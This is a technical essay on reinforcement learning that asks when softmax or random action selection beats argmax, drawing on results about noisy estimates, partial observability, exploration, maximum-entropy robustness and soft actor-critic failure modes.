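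In their tests, mellowmax did about as well overall as the softmax average and scored highest in three of the six games. A later paper, *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* (2020), replaces mellowmax's equal weights with softmax weights, so high-scoring actions count for more. This adds a second temperature for the designer to choose.

These experiments support the commenter on one point, since a hard maximum over noisy estimates can harm learning and a soft maximum can reduce some of that harm. But the trained agents still act greedily or almost greedily, and Double DQN prevents much of the same harm while still using an argmax.

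### Uncertainty that grows with time

The commenter claimed that uncertainty grows exponentially when an agent plans far ahead. The two sources he named, physics and approximate computation, affect the agent differently. A plan that depends on a thousand future coin tosses has an uncertain outcome, but its *expected* value may be easy to calculate, and the agent needs only that to compare plans.

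Physical randomness adds noise to the scores only if the agent estimates the expected value from a few simulated futures. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, the noise in a plan's score is 10 with one simulation, 1 with a hundred, and 0.1 with ten thousand. Errors in the agent's model are harder to remove, because every simulation repeats them.

An error that shifts every plan's score equally doesn't change which plan argmax picks. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether it will snow next week, and snow would lower the value of every route by 5. Its scores are very uncertain, but the differences between them aren't, so argmax still picks the right route. A planner can use this by simulating the same weather and traffic for each route, so that much of the randomness cancels when it compares them.

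Errors that differ between plans don't cancel. If one plan is better than another by 1, and each estimate has a separate error with standard deviation s, argmax picks the better plan this often:

| Separate error s | Chance of picking the better plan |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 100 | 50.3% |

An error that starts at 0.1 and doubles at every step passes 100 after ten steps. By then argmax is almost a coin toss, and the commenter is right that it selects mostly for noise. But softmax at α = 1 does no better, because the estimates typically differ by around 100, so it nearly always takes the higher one. Raising the temperature to several hundred also gives a coin toss. The selection rule matters very little when the scores contain almost no information.

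An agent can do better by relying less on its distant predictions. Suppose one plan costs the robot 1 more than the alternative in the first step, for a stop to charge its battery, and then earns 1 more in each of the next nine. Suppose also that the error in the predicted difference is 0.2 for the first step and doubles with every step after that, independently. A planner that adds up the predicted differences over a limited number of steps, and takes the plan with the higher total, does as follows:

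| Steps counted | True difference so far | Noise in the total | Chance of picking the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | nearly 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 6 | 4 | 7.4 | 71% |
| 10 | 8 | 118 | 53% |

All of these planners use argmax. The planner that looks one step ahead doesn't predict the benefit of charging, and in the one that looks ten steps ahead, noise hides that benefit. Three or four steps work best. The right number depends on how fast the errors grow, so a better model justifies looking further ahead. Instead of using a sharp cutoff, a planner can shrink each prediction according to its noise. This has much the same effect, because it barely changes the predictions for the first few steps and reduces those for the last ones almost to zero.

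Lowering the discount factor γ also shortens the horizon, and Thrun and Schwartz's results show a similar trade-off. With five actions and ε = 0.1, they expect Q-learning to fail on a path of seven moves unless γ is between about 0.82 and 0.85. If γ is higher, overestimation outweighs the differences between states, and if it is lower, discounting makes those differences too small to distinguish from the noise. Under their assumptions, no discount factor works for paths of eight moves or more, so the agent needs more accurate estimates.

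How quickly errors grow depends on the task. In Alrasheed and colleagues' robot-planning tests, planners with a learned model did almost as well on distant targets as planners with a perfect simulator, so prediction errors explained very little of the failure. But those tasks were simulated and of a kind the model had trained on. Predictions about markets or other people could get worse much faster.

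## When acting at random beats the best fixed choice

A greedy policy is provably optimal when the agent sees the whole state, the environment doesn't react to the agent's habits, and the Q-values are exact. If one of these conditions fails, the agent may have a good reason to choose at random.

### Places that look alike

Suppose the delivery robot reaches one of two junctions that look identical to its camera. At one, the customer is to the left, and at the other, to the right. A wrong turn leads back to the same junction. The robot has no memory, so its choice can depend only on what it sees now. If it always turns left, it delivers immediately at one junction and circles forever at the other. If it tosses a coin each time, it needs two tries on average at either junction.

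Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed that the difference can be arbitrarily large. Their example has two states that look the same and two actions. In each state, one action earns R and leads to the other state, while the other action earns −R and leads nowhere. The states need opposite actions. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the total discounted rewards are:

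| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | −8 at best |
| Coin toss at every step | 0 |
| Alternate between the two actions | 8 at worst |
| Best policy for an agent that sees the true state | 10 |

An agent that always takes the same action earns at most one reward before it gets stuck. Tossing a coin avoids this, but alternating is much better and only requires the agent to remember its last action.

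More generally, an agent with memory can keep a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything it has done and seen. The belief state contains all the information from that history that matters for the future, so the agent can treat its beliefs as the states of a fully observed decision process, where a deterministic policy is again optimal.

Tracking beliefs can take a lot of computation, though. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, call methods that estimate the hidden state "notoriously expensive" and look for good random policies without memory instead. Such policies often do fairly well, according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, but finding the best one is NP-hard.

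Applying softmax to learned Q-values doesn't reliably find the best stochastic policy. Singh and colleagues show that when an agent can't tell some states apart, the values it learns through Q-learning depend on the policy it followed while learning and on the assumption that it will later act deterministically.

### Too little experience

An agent can be in much the same position even when it sees everything. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. The robot learned to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favors the map, but it may misread the map of a new zoo. The otters' location is therefore partly hidden from the robot, even though the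 map shows it.

Ghosh and colleagues call this an *epistemic POMDP* (a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process). They model each new task as an environment drawn at random from all those consistent with the agent's training, weighted by how plausible they are. The agent doesn't know which environment was drawn. If its prior beliefs are right, its average reward in this POMDP equals its expected reward on new tasks.

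In one test of this idea, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost 1 point for each wrong answer and kept guessing until it was right. A deep Q-network trained on 10,000 pictures either named the item in a new picture immediately or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Two simple variants did better on new pictures, although all three performed equally well in training. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely without repeating any.

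How should an agent guess if it can't remember its earlier answers? Let p(y) be the probability, according to the agent, that label y is correct, and π(y) the probability that it guesses y. If y is correct, the agent needs 1/π(y) tries on average, so the expected number of tries is

$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

This is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). Suppose the agent considers only two labels and thinks one of them is 90% likely:

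| Rule | Chance of guessing the likelier label | Expected tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the likelier label | 100% | infinite |
| Match the beliefs | 90% | 2.0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 2.0 |
| Square-root rule | 75% | 1.6 |
| Likelier label first, then the other (needs memory) | 100% on the first try | 1.1 |

Whether the square-root rule is a softmax with a fixed temperature depends on how the agent scores the labels. If it scores each label by its probability of being right, no single temperature works for all pictures. Softmax gives the correct probabilities at α = 0.73 when the beliefs are 90% and 10%, at α = 0.43 when they are 99% and 1%, and at α = 0.99 when they are 60% and 40%. If the agent instead scores each label by the logarithm of that probability, α = 2 always gives the correct probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues give a version of this result, in which a maximum-entropy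 agent solves a similar guessing problem for one particular set of beliefs.

A general bonus for randomness can also fail badly. For example, an agent might be in a maze with 20 forks in a row. It knows that the way out is either left at every fork or right at every fork, but not which, and that any other path leads back to the start. If it can't remember earlier attempts, it should toss a coin at the first fork and then keep going the same way, which gets it out in two attempts on average. If it also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, the average rises to about 15 attempts. If it tosses a coin at every fork, the average is about a million. A deterministic agent that has settled on the wrong direction never gets out.

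The agent therefore has to act randomly in one place and decisively everywhere else. Soft actor-critic can vary its randomness from state to state because its entropy target applies only to the average over states. However, it acts most randomly where several actions scored about equally in training, which may not be where it is unsure what to do in a new environment.

Ghosh and colleagues' own algorithm ties randomness to uncertainty more directly. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training tasks and penalizes each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, with the results rescaled to sum to 1. It usually takes an action that the four policies agree on, and it chooses more randomly when they disagree.

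They compared their algorithm with a standard training method that included an entropy bonus, on four video games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, their algorithm did better in three games and about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, the standard agent's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of its untrained, random policy. Their algorithm avoided this. Some of the advantage came from having four policies, since a plain mixture of separately trained policies also beat the standard agent, though by less.

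An action can also have the highest expected score without being the best in any single environment. In one of their examples, an agent can stay put for 0 or choose between two moves. One move earns 1 and the other loses 2, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The best choice in either environment is to make the good move, but each move is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should stay put. Argmax on the expected rewards does this, while softmax would sometimes move.

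### Opponents who adapt

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses every game once the opponent notices. Picking among the three moves at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average against anyone. Game theorists call such a random choice a *mixed strategy*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player game with finitely many moves, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, has a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player can gain by switching.

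The right probabilities aren't always equal. Suppose a thief knows how often the delivery robot takes each route, but not which one it will take today. He waits on one of them, and if the robot comes that way it earns nothing. Otherwise it earns the route's usual score. The last column shows the robot's average earnings when the thief chooses the best place to wait:

| Rule | Main road (10) | Canal path (9) | Hill track (8.1) | Average earnings |
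|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Softmax, α = 1 | 65.9% | 24.2% | 9.9% | 2.98 |
| Softmax, α = 5 | 40.0% | 32.7% | 27.3% | 5.16 |
| Equal chances | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.70 |
| Best mix | 29.9% | 33.2% | 36.9% | 5.98 |

Softmax is far better than argmax here, but it can't produce the best mix at any temperature. The best mix uses the hill track most often, even though that track has the lowest score, and softmax never makes a lower-scoring option more likely than a higher-scoring one.

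Including the thief in the scores doesn't help. If he also plays his best mix, each route is worth 5.98 to the robot on average. Because the scores are equal, softmax would choose each route a third of the time, and the thief could exploit this by waiting on the main road. The robot's best probabilities leave the thief with no best place to wait, so they depend on what the thief gains or loses.

This matters for Dai's "fair fight" because competing AIs may well study and predict each other, and an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action could then lose badly. But a developer can still find the best mix by picking the one with the highest guaranteed average earnings, which is an argmax over policies instead of actions. The robot's choice only has to be unpredictable to the thief, not truly random.

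Mixing earns less than the best fixed choice when the opponent is predictable. If the thief always waits on the main road, the best mix earns 5.98, while a robot that has noticed his habit earns 9 by taking the canal path every time.

### Learning by trying

An agent that is still learning has another reason to vary its choices, because it can only learn how good an action is by trying it. Choosing by softmax on the current estimates is called *Boltzmann exploration*, and *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes it as widespread. One advantage, according to that paper, is that at a high enough temperature the agent's policy converges even if its model of the rewards has the wrong form, because small changes in the estimates cause only small changes in the probability of each choice.

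The usual test is a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several *arms* with unknown average payoffs. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. With a good method, regret grows more and more slowly, and the average loss per round approaches zero.

*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows how softmax can fail with just two arms. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives either 1 or 0 and is slightly better on average. Suppose the second arm gives 1 in 60% of rounds, and the agent lowers the temperature as α = 1/(3 ln t), where t is the round number.

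If the better arm has given only zero rewards by round 100, the agent estimates its value at 0. The agent's chance of trying that arm in any later round t is then at most t^−1.5, and these chances sum to at most about 0.2 over all remaining rounds. So the agent has at least an 80% chance of never trying the better arm again and losing 0.1 per round forever.

If the temperature falls more slowly, the agent instead keeps choosing the worse arm even after it has learned the payoffs. To prevent this with a gap of 0.1, α eventually has to fall to roughly 0.1/ln t, much lower than in the example. An agent that uses such a low temperature from the start can easily get stuck.

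Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues did find a schedule that works, which keeps α at 1 for a long time and then lowers it sharply. But to set it, the designer needs to know the gap between the arms and the number of rounds in advance. For two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, their formula keeps α at 1 for about the first 120,000 rounds, and the agent chooses almost evenly between the two arms during that time.

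Their explanation is that softmax ignores how uncertain each estimate is. Choosing by softmax is equivalent to adding random noise to every score, drawn from a Gumbel distribution and multiplied by α, and then picking the arm with the highest total. The noise has the same scale for every arm, whether the agent has tried that arm once or a thousand times.

They fix this by dividing each arm's noise by the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. An arm with 100 tries then gets a tenth as much noise as an arm with one. The probabilities of choosing each arm no longer follow the softmax formula, but regret now grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the designer doesn't need to know the gap. The best methods have slightly lower regret.

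### One unknown action

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) makes the same criticism of softmax methods in reinforcement learning. In its example, an agent has N actions. The first gives a reward of 1. Another gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the agent finds out which by trying it once. The rest give 0.999.

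Unless there are only a few rounds, the best strategy is to try the unknown action immediately. If it gives a reward of 2, the agent keeps choosing it and has no regret. If it gives −2, the agent has lost 3 compared with the safe action and chooses the safe action from then on. The average regret is 1.5, however many actions there are. This strategy uses no randomness. It is an argmax over values that include what the agent will learn, but computing such values is feasible only for the simplest problems.

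An agent that goes only by expected reward scores the unknown action at 0, so argmax never tries it. Softmax eventually does, but it can take a very long time because so many other actions score about 1. With 100 actions and α = 1, softmax picks the unknown action about once in 270 rounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that the regret of *soft Q-learning*, which chooses actions by softmax, grows in proportion to the number of actions even at the best temperature.

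*Thompson sampling*, one of the two repairs they discuss, draws one possible world at random according to the agent's current beliefs and takes the best action in that world. Here, it tries the unknown action half the time until it learns whether the action is good. If the action is good, the agent wastes one round on average before trying it, for a regret of 1. If the action is bad, trying it once gives a regret of 3. The average regret is therefore 2. The agent uses argmax on each draw, and the randomness comes from its beliefs and disappears as it learns.

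*K-learning* keeps the softmax but changes the scores. Instead of an action's expected value, it uses

$$\alpha \ln \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(Q/\alpha)\big]$$

where the average is over the agent's beliefs about Q. For an action whose value the agent knows, this is just the value. For an uncertain action, it is higher than the expected value. At α = 1, the unknown action scores 1.33 instead of 0. With 100 actions, the chance of trying it in the first round is:

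| Temperature | Softmax on expected values | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| α = 0.2 | 0.007% | 43% |
| α = 0.1 | 0.00005% | 99% |

Lowering the temperature makes ordinary softmax less likely to try the unknown action, but it makes K-learning more likely to try it. O'Donoghue and colleagues report that K-learning's regret is at most 2.2. In larger problems, where the exact average is hard to compute, K-learning gives each action a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that action more often, and it sets the temperature by a schedule.

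Another test used a grid where the agent must move right at every step to reach the only reward, and receives a small penalty for each move right. With 20 steps, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well as the grid got larger, but soft Q-learning didn't. Versions with neural networks gave similar results.

O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that softmax methods can perform extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty, but later work repeats their criticism of how these methods explore. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) calls Boltzmann exploration "undirected". *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) notes that K-learning uses a single temperature for the whole problem, and presents VAPOR, a method without this restriction.

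### Robustness to the worst case

Softmax gives exactly the right probabilities for one kind of disturbance, although it has mostly given the wrong ones so far. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studies an adversary who looks at the agent's policy and then changes the rewards to hurt the agent.

Suppose the adversary lowers the score of each route a by a cut c(a), where a negative cut raises the score. At α = 1, a budget ε limits the cuts:

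$$\ln \sum_a \exp(c(a)) \le \varepsilon$$

To find the worst case, write each cut as ε + ln w(a). The budget then just requires the positive numbers w(a) to add up to at most 1. The robot's average loss is ε + Σ π(a) ln w(a), which is largest when w equals π. At that point it equals ε minus the policy's entropy, so the robot is left with

$$\text{expected score} + \text{entropy} - \varepsilon$$

Apart from the constant ε, this is the maximum-entropy objective. Softmax maximizes it, so it has the best worst case over this set of disturbances.

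The smallest budget that lets the adversary leave all three of the delivery robot's scores unchanged is ln 3. With that budget, the worst-case score is 8.90 for argmax, 9.03 for equal chances and 9.32 for softmax. The adversary's best response to softmax is to make every route worth 9.32, which means lowering the main road's score by 0.68 but having to raise the canal path's by 0.32 and the hill track's by 1.22.

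Real disturbances rarely look like this. The thief, for example, lowers one score to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The adversary needs a budget of about 10 to do that on the main road, and the theorem then guarantees the softmax robot only 0.42. Against the actual thief, the softmax robot earns 2.98 and the best mix earns 5.98. So softmax gives the best protection against the theorem's adversary, but not necessarily against others.

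Eysenbach and Levine extend the result to changes in how the world responds to actions. Taking the logarithm of the total reward lets them convert a change in the transition probabilities into a change in reward. A similar argument then turns the limit on the adversary into an entropy bonus. The adversary can choose any transition probabilities that stay close enough to the original ones, on average over the states the agent visits. It can make a previously likely outcome very unlikely only if such changes are rare enough to keep the average within the limit. The set of allowed changes is larger when the policy has more entropy.

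This version gives only a lower bound on the worst-case reward, and the designer has to train the agent on a more pessimistic reward. That reward is the logarithm of the original reward, divided by the number of steps, plus a bonus for states where an action's outcome is unpredictable. Computing the bonus generally requires knowing the dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine also caution that their set differs from the ones in most work on robust control, so the guarantee may not carry over.

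*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible rewards, some reward function makes the maximum-entropy policy the most robust one. But that function is the logarithm of the most robust policy's probabilities, so a designer has to find that policy first.

In the experiments, maximum-entropy training often helped. Researchers trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. TD3 had learned a single route and almost always hit the barrier, while soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy method, used many routes and often got around it. In another task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and an optimizer looked for the most harmful way to move the hole. Both kinds of agent coped with small shifts. Only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded when the hole moved 1.5 or 2 centimeters, and neither succeeded when it moved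 farther.

Adding noise to a trained policy worked less well than training for maximum entropy. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy agent moved precisely when it was near dangerous areas and more randomly elsewhere, so it often got around a new obstacle. A standard agent with enough added noise could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the dangerous areas.

The amount of entropy also mattered. When the researchers moved the puck partway through a push, only the agent with the highest temperature coped with large shifts. On tasks where object masses changed, high-temperature agents roughly matched or beat two methods designed for robustness.

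One of the tests is less convincing because it scored the maximum-entropy agents on the same objective they were trained to maximize. On four control tasks, these agents did best under a worst-case reward equal to the original reward minus ln π(a | s). The average of that reward is the expected original reward plus the policy's entropy.

The puck results also depend on the agent still acting randomly after training. People who use soft actor-critic usually turn this randomness off at that point, which would remove much of the benefit of having several routes. An agent that could see the barrier, or remember which route had just failed, would need randomness less.

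### Is softmax the correct treatment of uncertainty?

The third commenter was right that uncertainty can make a fixed choice a bad one. But the right probabilities depend on things that the Q-values leave out, such as how plausible each possible world is, what an opponent stands to gain, or how often the agent has tried each action. One temperature applied to every score can't represent all of these. Softmax gives exactly the right probabilities in special cases, such as when a guesser scores labels by the logarithm of their probability or when an adversary has the budget described above.

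For Dai's claim, it matters what the agent maximizes over. Every optimal random policy in these examples solves a maximization problem in which the options are whole policies and the objective accounts for missing memory or an opponent. An agent that can solve such problems will randomize when that helps and otherwise act deterministically. It would rarely need to randomize if it had good memory and no one was trying to predict it.

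## Evidence from robots, simulated control and games

A direct test of Dai's claim would take one trained agent and let it choose by argmax in half of its trials and softmax in the other half. Haarnoja and colleagues did something close to this when they compared the mean action with sampling on Ant. Most experiments instead compare ways of training an agent. They change the objective or the value update, and the finished agents choose actions in much the same way.

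These experiments usually compare soft actor-critic with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. For continuous actions, a PPO actor outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian and samples its actions from it during training. After each batch of experience, the algorithm makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and it stops adjusting an action's probability once that probability has changed by about 20%. It then discards the batch, whereas soft actor-critic keeps its experience in a replay buffer and reuses it.

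PPO and soft actor-critic both sample their actions during training, and an operator can have either one take its mean action afterwards. If PPO outperforms soft actor-critic, the reason may be that it has no entropy bonus in its value estimates, that it learns from fresh data, or that its small steps suit the task, but it can't be that PPO used argmax and soft actor-critic used softmax.

### Taking entropy out of the critic

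Soft actor-critic uses entropy in two places. In the actor's loss, it spreads probability across the actions available now. In the critic's target, it raises the value of states where the agent will act randomly later. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) kept entropy in the actor's loss but removed it from the critic's target, and called the result SACLite. The SACLite actor still aims at a softmax, but of ordinary Q-values, which don't count future entropy.

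The simplest test is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 reward per step, and finishes when it reaches the right end. Actions lie between −1 and 1, and only those above 0.8 move it right. A uniform policy has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.7, so at α = 0.2 the agent receives a bonus of 0.14 per step, for a net gain of 0.09. At γ = 0.99, wandering forever is worth about 9, while walking straight to the exit loses at most 0.2.

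With a fixed temperature, soft actor-critic hardly ever reached the exit, while SACLite learned the task. When soft actor-critic adjusted its own temperature, it eventually succeeded every time, but it took longer because the temperature first had to fall far enough for the bonus to drop below 0.05. The problem disappeared in a version of the task that doesn't end at the right-hand position. The agent then gets the bonus wherever it goes, so the bonus gives it no reason to avoid that position.

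The bonus can also be negative. At soft actor-critic's usual entropy target of −1 per action dimension, the bonus subtracts α per dimension from the reward at each step, which encourages the agent to end the episode early. Yu and colleagues call both effects *reward inflation*. Their third variant, SACZero, subtracts a running average from the bonus so that it is zero on average.

A two-legged simulated robot had the same trouble as the agent in the chain. It earns a reward of up to 300 for walking to a distant point and loses 100 if it falls. After about a million training steps, the robot trained with soft actor-critic started doing the splits. It couldn't fall in that position, so it could collect entropy bonuses until time ran out. The bonuses had mostly faded by 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still recovering at 2 million. Robots trained with SACLite and SACZero recovered quickly.

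Yu and colleagues then compared the algorithms on 26 tasks, with nine runs of each and the same settings for all three:

| Tasks | Number | SACLite compared with soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, reward only for success | 4 | Much better at pushing and at picking up objects |
| Walking, landing and driving in two dimensions | 4 | Better on both walking tasks, reliable on all four |
| Standard running and hopping robots | 4 | About equal |
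| DeepMind control tasks | 8 | Much better on three, about equal on five |
| Navigation with a safety limit | 6 | Faster on four; on the other two, only SACLite kept within the limit |

The arm tasks have no early ending, so reward inflation can't explain the gap there. Yu and colleagues suggest two other causes. First, the average bonus changes as α changes, so the critic's training targets keep shifting. Second, the bonus may lead the critic to assign high values to the wrong states. SACZero removes only the first cause. It matched SACLite at pushing a box, which suggests that shifting targets caused the gap on that task. It did worse than SACLite at sliding a puck and at picking things up, which suggests that the second cause matters on those tasks.

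Haarnoja and colleagues had tested their algorithm mainly on running and hopping robots, where the results were equal. This may explain why researchers took so long to notice.

One argument for keeping the bonus in the critic is robustness, since Eysenbach and Levine proved their guarantee for the full maximum-entropy objective. Yu and colleagues trained one agent with the bonus in the critic (soft actor-critic) and one without it (SACLite) to cross a square room. They then tested both with an L-shaped obstacle in the way, drawing each agent's actions at random. Over 500 attempts, soft actor-critic averaged 9.46 and SACLite 9.68, where the maximum without the obstacle is about 10.3. This is one small task, but it suggests that the agents get around obstacles because they act randomly, not because the critic rewards randomness.

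### The same change on Atari games

In Atari games the agent chooses among at most 18 joystick actions, so the actor can represent softmax exactly and avoids the problem with single-peaked Gaussians. Soft actor-critic still performs badly there. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) changed one part of the algorithm at a time to find out why. They too kept entropy in the actor but removed it from the critic, which produced large gains over the standard version across 20 games.

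The table below scores each method on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, so a few extreme games can't dominate it. SD-SAC and TES-SAC are earlier attempts to fix soft actor-critic for Atari, and Adam LMCDQN is a recent method that learns Q-values and explores by adding noise to its training updates.

| Method | 20 games | 10 games that are hard to explore |
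|---|---|---|
| Adam LMCDQN | 104% | 59% |
| Soft actor-critic without critic entropy | 92% | 70% |
| DQN | 78% | 47% |
| SD-SAC | 76% | 21% |
| TES-SAC | 72% | 30% |
| PPO | 68% | 32% |

Soft actor-critic performed poorly with the entropy bonus in its critic, but better than DQN without it. Removing the bonus also made it the best of all on the hard games, ahead of Adam LMCDQN. The version that explored best had no bonus in its critic, even though researchers often justify the bonus as an aid to exploration.

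When Asad and colleagues fixed α and tuned it separately for each game, both versions could do well, so the critic's entropy isn't harmful in itself. The failure appeared when the algorithm adjusted α automatically. A likely reason is that entropy in the critic creates a feedback loop, in which a change in α alters the scores, then the policy, then the policy's entropy, and so α again. The entropy bonus can also be large. With 18 actions it is at most 2.9α per step, but at γ = 0.99 it can total as much as 289α. Even α = 0.01 could then add 2.9 to the value of a state, in games where the agent may go a long time without scoring.

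They also tried a small fixed entropy weight in the critic, chosen separately for each game. This raised the average from 92% to only 95%, well within the margin of error, and some of that gain must come from picking the best of several settings after seeing the scores.

When Asad and colleagues removed entropy from the actor as well, soft actor-critic fell to the level of random play. Four related methods of theirs, which use a KL penalty to keep the new policy close to the previous one, also collapsed when the actor took one training step per update. With ten steps per update, they scored between 63% and 112% without any entropy term, though each run took about 32 hours instead of 12. Training therefore seems to need either an entropy bonus or a KL penalty to stop the policy from becoming deterministic too early.

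These experiments vary the value update and, in the last case, the training objective. They support the third commenter to the extent that a soft actor helps an agent learn, but they count against the fully soft method he named, because the damage came from the part that makes it a maximum-entropy method over many steps.

### A trap made of entropy

Reward inflation depends on some episodes lasting longer than others. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show that entropy can mislead an agent even when every path has the same length.

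In their example, the agent makes two choices, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first choice leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second choice between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other gives −20. In the bad state, every choice gives −1. To get the most reward, the agent should go to the good state and then choose a number between −0.1 and 0.1.

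The soft value of a state is again a log-sum-exp, with an integral over the actions. If all the useful actions have the same score and cover a range of width w, this comes to

$$\text{score} + \alpha \ln w$$

The safe range in the good state has width 0.2, so at α = 1 the state's soft value is 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61. The actions that score −20 add almost nothing to the integral. In the bad state, all actions score −1 and cover a width of 2, so its soft value is −1 + ln 2 = −0.31. After discounting at γ = 0.99, moving to the good state scores −0.60 and moving to the bad state scores −0.30. The agent prefers the bad state because it can choose freely among all the actions there.

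| | Moving to the good state | Moving to the bad state | Chance of choosing the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward available | 1 | −1 | |
| Soft score, α = 1 | −0.60 | −0.30 | 57% |
| Soft score, α = 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.85 | 0.05% |

The exact soft policy at α = 1 earns about −0.15 on average, compared with 1 for the best policy. The trained soft actor-critic agent did worse. Its mean settled in the middle of the wrong half, and nearly all its attempts ended in the bad state. A Gaussian can't spread evenly over the safe range without some risk of losing 20, so the actor in the good state had to become very narrow and gave up even more entropy. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with the trained actors, the good state scores −1.70 and the bad one −0.49. PPO, run without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

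In this example, the agent prefers the bad state only when the temperature α is above about 0.87. At 0.2, a common setting, it behaves almost perfectly. But Zhang and colleagues show that at any temperature above zero, a large enough reward for the bad state creates the trap. At α = 0.2 that reward has to be at least 0.54, so the agent would prefer a reward of 0.6 for sloppy actions to a reward of 1 for careful ones.

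The entropy bonus an agent loses by acting precisely grows with the number of things it has to control. If one action has to be right to within a tenth of its range, the agent loses α ln 10, or 2.3α. A drone that has to set four rotors that precisely loses 9.2α at each such step, and a humanoid with 21 joints loses 48α.

### From one trap to any policy

Zhang and colleagues generalise the example into a theorem. Take any decision process with continuous actions, any state in it, and any way of acting there, however foolish. They show how to add states to the process so that three things hold:

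- The policy with the highest reward stays the same.
- Nothing changes at the other original states.
- The maximum-entropy policy at the chosen state becomes the foolish one.

The construction adds an intermediate state before each state that the agent could have reached. There, one range of actions leads to the original state and another leads to a dead end. Narrowing the first range lowers the intermediate state's soft value, and widening the second raises it. Adjusting the widths and the dead end's reward can give each intermediate state any soft value, and these values determine how the agent acts one step earlier. An agent that maximizes only reward ignores the dead ends because they give less of it.

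Applying this at every state produces a process in which the best maximum-entropy policy earns as little reward as the worst policy in the original process, while the best ordinary policy earns as much as before. More training doesn't help, because the bad policy is the one that maximizes the soft objective.

The limit of Cen and colleagues, under which the soft-optimal policy loses at most α ln|A|/(1 − γ), applies to a finite set of actions. With continuous actions, the width w of the useful range can be arbitrarily small, so ln w has no lower bound and the loss can be arbitrarily large.

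The theorem shows that such traps are possible, not that they are common. Each trap is also designed for a temperature fixed in advance. In the toy example, lowering α afterwards would let the agent escape. Experiments are needed to find out whether real control problems contain such traps.

### Six control tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six simulated tasks, with five runs of each:

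| Task | What the agent controls | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Steering and throttle of a car following a curve at speed | PPO |
| Quadrotor | The speeds of four rotors, to follow a straight path | PPO |
| Opencat | Eight joints of a small four-legged robot | PPO |
| Acrobot | The elbow of a two-part arm that has to swing up and balance | Soft actor-critic |
| Obstacle2D | A point that has to get around a wall | Soft actor-critic |
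| Hopper | The joints of a one-legged robot | Soft actor-critic |

The first three tasks need precise actions at critical moments, when a mistake is hard to undo. Soft actor-critic learned quickly in a simplified version of the quadrotor task, where the agent controls only the total thrust and the pitch. It failed when the agent had to control four separate rotors, while PPO succeeded with the same starting positions and dynamics.

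The comparison with PPO can't by itself show that entropy was to blame, because PPO differs in many other ways. So Zhang and colleagues trained a plain critic, which the agent didn't use, alongside the soft critic, on the same stored experience but without the entropy term. When the car was about to leave its path, the soft critic gave high scores to a broad region of actions, and the actor chose one near the middle, which took the car further off course. The plain critic gave high scores only to a small region of actions that brake and steer the car back, as PPO had learned to do. The same thing happened with the quadrotor, where the soft critic favored too little thrust to stay in the air.

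This is better evidence than the learning curves, since only the value update differs between the two critics. The soft actor-critic agent had the experience it needed to find the right action, but the entropy term obscured that action.

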